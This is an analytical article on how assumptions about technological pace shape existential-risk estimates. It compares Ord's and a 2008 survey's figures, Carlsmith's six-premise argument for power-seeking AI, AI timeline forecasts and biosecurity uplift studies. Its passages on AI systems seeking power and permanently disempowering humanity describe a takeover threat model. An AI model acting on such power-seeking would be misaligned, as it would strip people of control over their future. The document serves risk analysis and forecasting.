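# How assumptions about the pace of technological progress affect comparative estimates of existential risk

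## Existential risk estimates and the pace they assume

An existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters estimate these probabilities to compare the risks from advanced AI (AI able to do at least most human intellectual work), engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, and natural hazards such as asteroids. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 such quantified claims across 13 kinds of hazard. They argue that setting priorities among the hazards, or trading one off against another, requires some such numbers.

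Several of the largest risk estimates are for technologies that nobody has built yet. Anyone who makes such an estimate assumes, whether or not they state it, how fast technology will advance. This is the estimate's *pace assumption*. Nick Bostrom made such an assumption in *Existential Risks* (2002), one of the field's founding papers, when he gave "accelerating technological progress" as the reason humankind might be nearing a critical phase.

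### Terms

A *global catastrophe* is a disaster short of extinction, and authors set different minimum death tolls for it. The influenza pandemic of the early twentieth century killed 3–6% of the world's population, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). It counts as a global catastrophe if the minimum is a million deaths, but not if it is a tenth of humanity.

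The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far: 0.1% a year, say. Adding it up over a period gives the *cumulative risk*, H, and H in turn gives the probability P that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period:

$$H=\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad P=1-e^{-H}$$

Here λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t and T is the length of the period. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year for a century gives H = 0.1 and P of about 9.5%. P is slightly below 10% because each year's hazard applies only if the world has survived the earlier years. The gap between H and P is large when risk is high. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a formal model of AI development, has a reference scenario with a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

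*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear war is the usual example, since every further year with large arsenals adds a little to the total. *Transition risk* comes from passing through a change, such as the first deployment of a superintelligent AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) calls this step risk and expects the cumulative risk to jump when such a system appears and then level off, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a system with the right goals can prevent other catastrophes. Waiting automatically adds to state risk but not to transition risk, although it may change how well prepared people are when the transition comes.

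### Two published comparisons

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risk and circulated an informal questionnaire. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone, before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 19% for extinction from all causes and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. The medians for individual risks need not add up to the total, because each is a separate median and nuclear wars also count among wars. Still, readers usually treat AI as contributing 5 of the 19 percentage points, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did when it built a model on the survey.

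The other comparison comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The rows below for "other" and "unforeseen" risks come from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book. A dash means the list has no such row.

| Hazard | Sandberg and Bostrom: extinction before 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
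|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | part of "other" |
| All wars | 4% | — |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% | — |
| Climate change | — | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | — | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural hazards together | — | about 1 in 10,000 |
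| Other human-made risks | — | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | — | 1 in 30 |
| All causes | 19% | 1 in 6 |

The totals are close (1 in 6 is about 17%), but *AI's share*, the estimated risk from advanced AI divided by the estimated risk from all sources, is about a quarter in the 2008 survey and 60% in Ord's table.

Part of that gap arises because the survey's questions were about deaths, while Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk. A badly misaligned system might well keep people alive in a future they no longer control. Ord's estimates also cover a period about twenty years longer.

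The severity of the outcome matters within the survey too, since AI stands out in these comparisons only when the question is about extinction or something close to it. The median estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a million people is 10%, far below the estimates for natural pandemics (60%) and wars (98%). The median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5% for AI, but they are 10% and 1% for nuclear war, and 5% and 0.05% for natural pandemics. So the respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would also cause extinction, whereas a pandemic on that scale almost certainly would not.

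### Judgements, not frequencies

The large estimates above are degrees of belief, not measurements. Beard and colleagues distinguish probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in, from probability as a frequency, which an observer gets by counting past events. Nobody can count past extinctions of humanity. Natural hazards are a partial exception, because humans have a long record of surviving them. Ord points out that humans have been around for some 2,000 centuries, and at a risk of 1% per century the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1% per century, unless it has recently risen. No comparable record exists for new or future technologies.

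Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking their survey "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they suspected several biases, including people's tendency to give a danger a higher total estimate when it is broken into parts. Open Philanthropy guesses that people who attend such a conference and fill in such a form are unusually worried to begin with.

Ord also says plainly that his figures are subjective. He wants readers to take the order of magnitude from them and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this is too confident, since uncertainty about the order of magnitude might remain after years of study. It also finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" in Ord's table includes deliberate misuse of an obedient system. Later forecasters disagree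 too. In a tournament that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on, one group put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another put it at 6%.

### Where the pace assumption sits

A technology cannot cause a catastrophe before it exists, so any estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe by a given date depends partly on how likely advanced AI is to exist by then.

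Ord states his pace assumption explicitly. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 10 estimate for AI combines a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, which is the pace assumption, with a chance of about 20% that humanity then loses control of its future. The 20% is a *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that the stated event has happened.

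Ord took his assumption about the pace of AI progress largely from AI researchers. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book published in Nautilus, cites a 2016 survey in which researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it uses this as the starting point for assessing the risk. People who give a 50% chance by 2061 presumably give a higher chance by 2120, when Ord's hundred years end. If Ord's description of AI and the survey's mean roughly the same thing, then his 50% for the century assumes slower progress than the researchers expected.

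The assumption is easy to miss when the headline estimate is quoted alone. McAleese finds Ord's 10% estimate reasonable provided that superintelligent AI has "a high probability" of being created this century, but Ord himself put that probability at about 50%.

Participants in the 2008 survey gave only their final probabilities, so readers cannot tell what pace of progress they assumed. Open Philanthropy notes that the 5% estimate for AI presumably includes some view of when advanced AI will arrive and how much preparation will be in place by then. One participant could have reached 5% by thinking that AI was 50% likely to arrive before 2100 and 10% likely to be fatal if it did. Another could have thought it was 10% likely to arrive and 50% likely to be fatal. If both then learned that AI would arrive before 2100, the first would raise the estimate to 10% and the second to 50%.

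AI and some other risks in the table depend on when a technology arrives. Molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would have to be developed before it could kill anyone, and the respondents gave nanotechnology weapons the same 5% as AI. Engineered pandemics depend partly on future progress, since laboratories can already alter pathogens but Ord expects most of the danger to come as the technology matures. Nuclear war needs no new invention. The risk from future technology also varies over the century, as Open Philanthropy observes too. It is small at first, presumably peaks later, and perhaps declines again as defences improve. An average hazard rate for the whole century does not show these changes.

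Existential risk estimates also depend, less obviously, on how much time people have to respond. Beard and colleagues generally read risk assessments as "business as usual" figures, in which people go on reducing risk about as much as they do now. Ord's business-as-usual estimate is about 1 in 3, but he halves it to 1 in 6 because he expects signs of danger and near misses to make people do more to reduce the risk as AI and biotechnology mature. If the technologies went from harmless to catastrophic in a couple of years, there would be fewer warnings and less chance to act on them, and the halving would be harder to defend.

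### Fast is not the same as good

People discussing "optimism" about technology often conflate the pace of AI, the pace of technology as a whole, and how well people expect things to turn out.

AI can progress faster or slower than other technologies. A participant in 2008 who expected molecular nanotechnology by 2040 but no advanced AI before 2150 might have given a high total risk, with none of it from AI. Someone with the dates reversed could have given the same total, with nearly all of it from AI. Assuming that technological progress will be fast is not enough to determine which of them is right.

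A person who is *optimistic about pace* expects technology to advance quickly, whether or not they expect the results to be good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. It expects the resulting challenges to include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, but it also expects large improvements in the quality of life.

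Ord now holds something like the opposite combination, slower progress and still a great deal of worry. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July 2026, he said that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. His median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to take over the world and to at least double the speed of scientific progress, was 2038. Yet he favours a moratorium on superintelligence, and he said that expecting a long wait does little to make the possibility of a short one less worrying. (A median of 2038 is also a far faster pace than even odds for the century, though the two definitions differ.)

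So nobody can infer a forecaster's risk estimate solely from when they expect advanced AI to arrive. A forecaster who expects it in ten years may give a much lower risk than one who expects it in sixty, because the first thinks it will be easy to control.

The dates alone don't determine AI's share of existential risk either. Removing AI from Ord's table leaves a total of roughly 9%, with engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks the largest at 1 in 30 each. But that total holds the other risks fixed, and a world too slow to build advanced AI in a hundred years would probably be slow at biotechnology as well. Faster progress in all fields would raise the risk from AI and some of the other risks, so AI's share could rise or fall. One question is therefore under what conditions a change in the assumed pace raises or lowers that share.

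The other question is how, if at all, to detect and correct bias in the *baseline*, the starting probability or expected course of events from which a forecaster adjusts. If the baseline is biased towards fast or slow progress, every estimate built on it shares that bias. A correction would also have to avoid introducing another bias.

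## How the arrival date of advanced AI enters the estimate of its risk

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is a chance of arrival multiplied by a conditional risk. That shortcut works if the conditional risk is the same whenever advanced AI arrives. If it changes with the arrival date, the calculation has to go year by year. Let a(t) be the probability that advanced AI first exists in year t and that no existential catastrophe has happened before then. Let c(t,T) be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by a deadline T, given that it arrived in year t. The risk from AI by the deadline is then

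$$R(T)=\sum_{t\le T} a(t)\,c(t,T)$$

The pace assumption mainly affects a(t), since a forecaster who expects faster progress puts more of the probability in early years. It can also affect c(t,T), because the arrival year determines how long people have had to prepare and how many years remain before the deadline.

An invented example with a deadline of 2100 shows the size of the effect. The last column uses an assumed total of 9% for all other risks, roughly Ord's total without AI.

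| | Arrival by 2100 | Conditional risk | AI risk by 2100 | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 90% | 10% | 9% | 50% |
| Slow progress | 40% | 10% | 4% | 31% |
| Slow progress, and people use the delay to prepare | 40% | 5% | 2% | 18% |

Slower arrival cuts the estimate by a factor of 2.25, and better preparation cuts it by a further factor of 2.

Experts disagree about the arrival date by more than this. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the middle half of them put the chance of automation anywhere from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. If each of these experts accepted a 10% conditional risk, and catastrophe followed soon after arrival, their risk estimates would run from 0.1% to 6% for 2048 and from 2.5% to 10% for 2103. The estimates for 2048 would differ by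 a factor of 60 even though the experts agreed on the conditional risk.

### The window effect

If advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually in both of the table's rows with a 10% conditional risk, the risk from AI over all time is 10% in both, ignoring the chance that some other catastrophe comes first. Of those 10 percentage points, 9 fall before 2100 with fast progress, compared with 4 with slow progress. AI is no more dangerous in the fast case. The "by 2100" estimate is higher only because more of the risk falls within the estimate's *window*, the period it covers.

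State risks such as nuclear war, by contrast, build up roughly in proportion to the length of the window. AI's share of the total risk therefore depends heavily on when the window ends. Suppose the other risks add 0.1% a year from 2026 and AI brings a 10% risk in the year it arrives. If AI arrives in 2040, its share is about 80% for a window ending in 2050 and about 60% for one ending in 2100. If it arrives in 2060, its share is zero for the window ending in 2050 and still about 60% for the one ending in 2100. Two people who expect different arrival dates could therefore give very different estimates of AI's share by 2050 but agree about its share by 2100.

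An estimate of risk by a fixed date can also leave out danger that comes some time after advanced AI arrives. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans within two years and within thirty years of being able to outperform them at every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%. If the danger comes mainly from vastly superhuman systems, an arrival in 2095 adds little to the risk by 2100, even though it may add a lot to the risk by 2130.

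The same survey gives a rough idea of how much the time window matters. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. They asked another group the same question about the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups, and the mean was 16.2% without a deadline and 14.4% with one. Respondents apparently expect most of the risk to fall within a century, but a 25-year window would probably not cover most of it.

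### Carlsmith's six premises

When a published estimate is broken into explicit steps, a reader can change the assumption about pace and leave the others alone. For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written by Joseph Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability of one kind of existential catastrophe by 2070, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would involve.

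His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
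| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. The assumption about pace is premise 1, that APS systems will become feasible by 2070. The other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%, so the overall estimate is 7.9% times the probability a reader gives premise 1. A reader who gives it 30% gets an estimate of 2.4%, and one who gives it 90% gets 7.1%.

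In Carlsmith's original estimate, assuming faster progress cannot raise the risk very much. He revised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, but changing premise 1 alone could not have raised it that far, so he must have raised the probability of at least one of the other five premises. Someone confident that APS systems are a century away, however, would put the risk by 2070 close to zero.

Carlsmith also notes that a later deadline would raise the total, which is the window effect. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers would probably live to see whether the claims came true, and he says the main arguments don't depend on the systems arriving in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument without the date and requires only that the relevant systems arrive in the "not-too-distant future", but a comparison with other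 hazards would need a specific date.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied his own probabilities to Carlsmith's argument and got 3%, then about 4% after reconsidering premise 4. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more hopeful about possible remedies, so the gap between their estimates has little to do with pace. Nate Soares, whose response Shah summarised in the same newsletter, did disagree with Carlsmith about pace and expected the relevant systems significantly sooner.

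Changing only premise 1 is arithmetically valid but may produce a bad forecast. Premise 3 is about how hard it is to build safe systems, which presumably depends on how much safety research people have done by the time they try. Someone who moves the arrival date from 2060 to 2030 should therefore reconsider premise 3 as well.

### Does an earlier arrival also raise the conditional risk?

The simplest argument that the arrival date affects the risk is that an early arrival leaves less time for research on making AI safe and for governments to set up institutions that could oversee it. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022, when he was writing, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these guesses, the risk would be 40% if superintelligence arrived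 in 2032 and 10% if it arrived in 2062. The expected arrival date would therefore make a large difference to the risk estimate even for someone certain that superintelligence will come this century.

McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the straight line is a guess. He lists reasons it might bend. Safety researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down, or their numbers may grow and speed up the work. Research may also become more useful as the arrival date approaches, because researchers can experiment on systems more like the ones that will be dangerous. If so, a delay that froze AI at its present level would reduce risk less than the straight line implies. AI may also take over part of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems working autonomously have already beaten human experts on one safety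 research problem. Much more safety research may soon be done in a year than was done in 2022, but so may much more research on making AI more capable.

Delay could also raise the conditional risk. One reason, which McAleese mentions, is a *hardware overhang*. If developers stopped training more capable systems for ten years while chip makers kept making faster and cheaper chips, there would be enough computing power when development resumed to train a far larger system or run a huge number of copies. AI might then become dangerous within months, with few of the warnings that Ord counts on.

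Delay may also increase the number of developers. If few organisations can build advanced AI today, a long wait gives other companies and states time to catch up. Carlsmith lists the number of relevant actors and the competition between them among the key risk factors in decisions about whether to deploy a dangerous system. With more developers, there is a greater chance that one will be careless, and the careful ones face more pressure to hurry.

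Whether these arguments hold depends on why progress is slow. If AI is late because chips stopped improving, no overhang builds up. If it is late because the research is hard for everyone, newcomers may join the field without getting near a dangerous system. An overhang is most likely when something holds back only AI development, such as a ban on large training runs that leaves chip production untouched. If an estimate assumes slow progress without giving a cause, readers can't tell whether the conditional risk should go up or down.

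AI researchers are split on how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose a faster rate, 27% the current one and 35% a slower one. AI Impacts ran the latest edition of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. This time 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The share choosing a much slower rate rose from 5% to 9%.

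These answers are weak evidence about conditional risk. A respondent might choose a faster rate for its medical benefits while thinking that it makes catastrophe more likely. Respondents in 2023 were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which excludes the possibility that careful developers slow down and reckless ones overtake them.

Most of the survey's questions about catastrophe set no deadline, so the window effect can't drive changes in the answers between editions. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence* (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, supposing such machines exist, fell from 14% to 9%. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved again, to 2042, and the median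 probability of extinction or severe disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling may partly reflect people's habit of answering in round numbers. As a group, respondents don't seem to consistently treat an earlier arrival as more dangerous, although different people answered each time and averages can hide a link within individual forecasts.

### Measured progress in 2026

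METR, a non-profit research group, produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the horizon for software tasks as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles every 7 months. For more recent models, it doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*.

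Converting this trend into an arrival date requires one more assumption about how long a horizon counts as advanced AI. If the threshold is a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double a little over seven times from 12 hours. It would reach that length in mid-2030 at the old rate and in spring 2028 at the new one. The choice of rate barely affects an estimate of risk by 2100, because both dates are well before then. It affects the conditional risk much more, because the new rate halves the time left to prepare.

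The extrapolation may be wrong, which would affect the estimate to 2100. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a gap of more than a year's progress even at the faster rate. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. He also notes that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam supports this point with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

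Whether progress is speeding up is also in dispute. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and reported on 5 November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its rough estimate that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounts for 80% of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a similar doubling on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. He adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in publicly released models alone. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

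Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. A forecaster who used only METR's report would be relying heavily on one company and on data that almost nobody has seen.

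### Arrival forecasts and what they forecast

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. In the table below, LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
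|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
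| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI able to take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development towards superintelligence | 2027 |

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*. Mother Jones quotes him as saying the explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". In 2022, the dates McAleese collected for human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2066, including 2041 from forecasters on the website Metaculus.

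The LEAP forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, come with a condition that is easy to drop. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 is the median date on the supposition that it does. That works out at very roughly 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. With a 10% conditional risk, the same forecast gives a 4% risk by 2050 and 8% by 2100. (The institute has also said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.)

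The gap between the first two rows of the table is odder, because tasks and occupations ought to be nearly the same thing. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap, about 70 years, and could not explain it. They also found that respondents asked to name the year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those asked to give the probability for a given year expected it in 34. With a 10% conditional risk, the estimated risk reaches 5% in 2042 under the 2024 forecast for tasks, but not until 2098 under the forecast for occupations. Survey respondents may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, while Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

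The arrival date and the conditional risk in an estimate have to refer to the same event. On a loose enough definition, advanced AI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 22% thought that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small to be strong evidence. Anyone who agrees with the 22% has to set the arrival probability at 100%, but then can't use a conditional risk meant for superintelligence.

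### If adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether the arrival date is the right thing to forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to be slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with adoption slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

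On this view, a capable system has little power until people give it some, so the conditional risk should be counted from the date of widespread use. If researchers invent the relevant methods in 2035 and adoption takes another 30 years, the period to 2050 contains almost none of the risk. The period to 2100 still contains most of it, but that estimate should also be lower, because people would have had 30 years to notice and fix failures. The view therefore lowers AI's share of the total risk even if one accepts the table's forecasts of early arrival.

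Naam's data fit this picture, since AI inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than the benchmark results suggest. AI research is harder to reconcile with it, because AI companies can use their own systems long before hospitals or banks do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that staff at the leading companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all of their coding. It predicts that AI research will be automated before most other work, partly because the work is digital and success is easy to measure. If a system could become dangerous while only its developer is using it, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would give little protection.

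## How the pace of technology changes the other risks

A forecaster who assumes faster AI progress but leaves the estimates for every other hazard unchanged is treating those hazards as unrelated to AI. That is hard to defend for most of the non-AI risk in Ord's table, which totals roughly 9 percentage points. About 8.7 of those points come from engineered pandemics, other human-made risks and unforeseen ones, all of which depend on technology that people are still developing. The remaining 0.3 comes from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural hazards.

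### Engineered pandemics

As biotechnology improves, people with less skill and simpler laboratories can repeat what only the best groups could do a few years earlier. This worries Ord, who says in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that one of them is able to grows as more people gain the skills. He thinks language models speed up a spread of skills that was already under way.

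The same progress helps defenders. Before Covid, vaccines usually took many years to develop. Experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Ord also has hopes for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a new pathogen in waste water before anyone has symptoms. Better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could clean indoor air. These methods work against pathogens that nobody has seen before, and research on them doesn't help attackers.

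A faster pace of technology pushes estimates of pandemic risk both up and down, and the net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders can use the new tools sooner. Defenders have far more researchers, but they also have more to do once a tool is invented, such as fitting air filters in millions of buildings. Ord was disappointed by how little the British and American governments spent after Covid on preparing for future pandemics.

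Slow progress would not remove the present danger from pathogen research either. Some scientists already make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible in order to study them, and Ord says that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory.

The largest survey of expert opinion on the effect of AI in particular is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%. Participants then answered again, supposing that AI had reached various capabilities. When they supposed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology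 Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%. The generalists answered similarly.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5%. Their earlier estimate of pandemic risk had assumed that AI would take at least five years longer to reach this level.

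There is some reason not to take the answers literally. Later in 2025, the institute asked 77 forecasters a nearly identical question that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median was still 0.3%. These were partly different kinds of experts, and some may not have known about o3's result. But people who imagine AI passing a hard virology test may also imagine that much else has changed, so when AI passes the test and the world looks much the same, they see little reason to raise their estimate.

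#### A trial in the laboratory

The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

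So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. AI seemed most useful for growing cells, where participants got workable step-by-step instructions, and less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

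Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. Models have improved since the study, and people have had more practice with them. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could do the tasks separately, so even the few who succeeded might not have managed the whole process in the real world. Hands-on skill may also matter less in future. *Risky Business*, a review by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how automated laboratories that customers use remotely are removing the need for years of training. If most of the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, progress in automation could raise the risk more than better advice from a chatbot.

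The forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Supposing that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. But their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

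Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests and overestimated how quickly it would give beginners practical help. If AI passes a virology test five years earlier than expected, forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that the danger will also arrive five years earlier.

A fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths does not imply a fivefold increase in existential risk. Such an epidemic would kill about one person in 80,000. Helping a beginner reproduce a known virus could make it more likely without bringing anyone much closer to a pathogen that could kill everybody. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics already allows for a century of progress in biotechnology, so multiplying it by five would count some of that progress twice.

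The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought fairly ordinary policies could cancel most of the increase. But passing and enforcing the laws takes years, and faster AI progress leaves less time to do it.

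### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is a state risk, so it keeps adding to total risk even if technology stands still. At Ord's rate of 1 in 1,000 per century, five centuries of stagnation would add about 0.5%. That calculation holds politics and arsenals constant, which is unrealistic even over a few years. Nuclear risk can change for reasons that have little to do with how fast technology advances. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that it had gone up since he wrote his book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the main nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026, and he thought it likely that arsenals would grow. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45% of the field's money.

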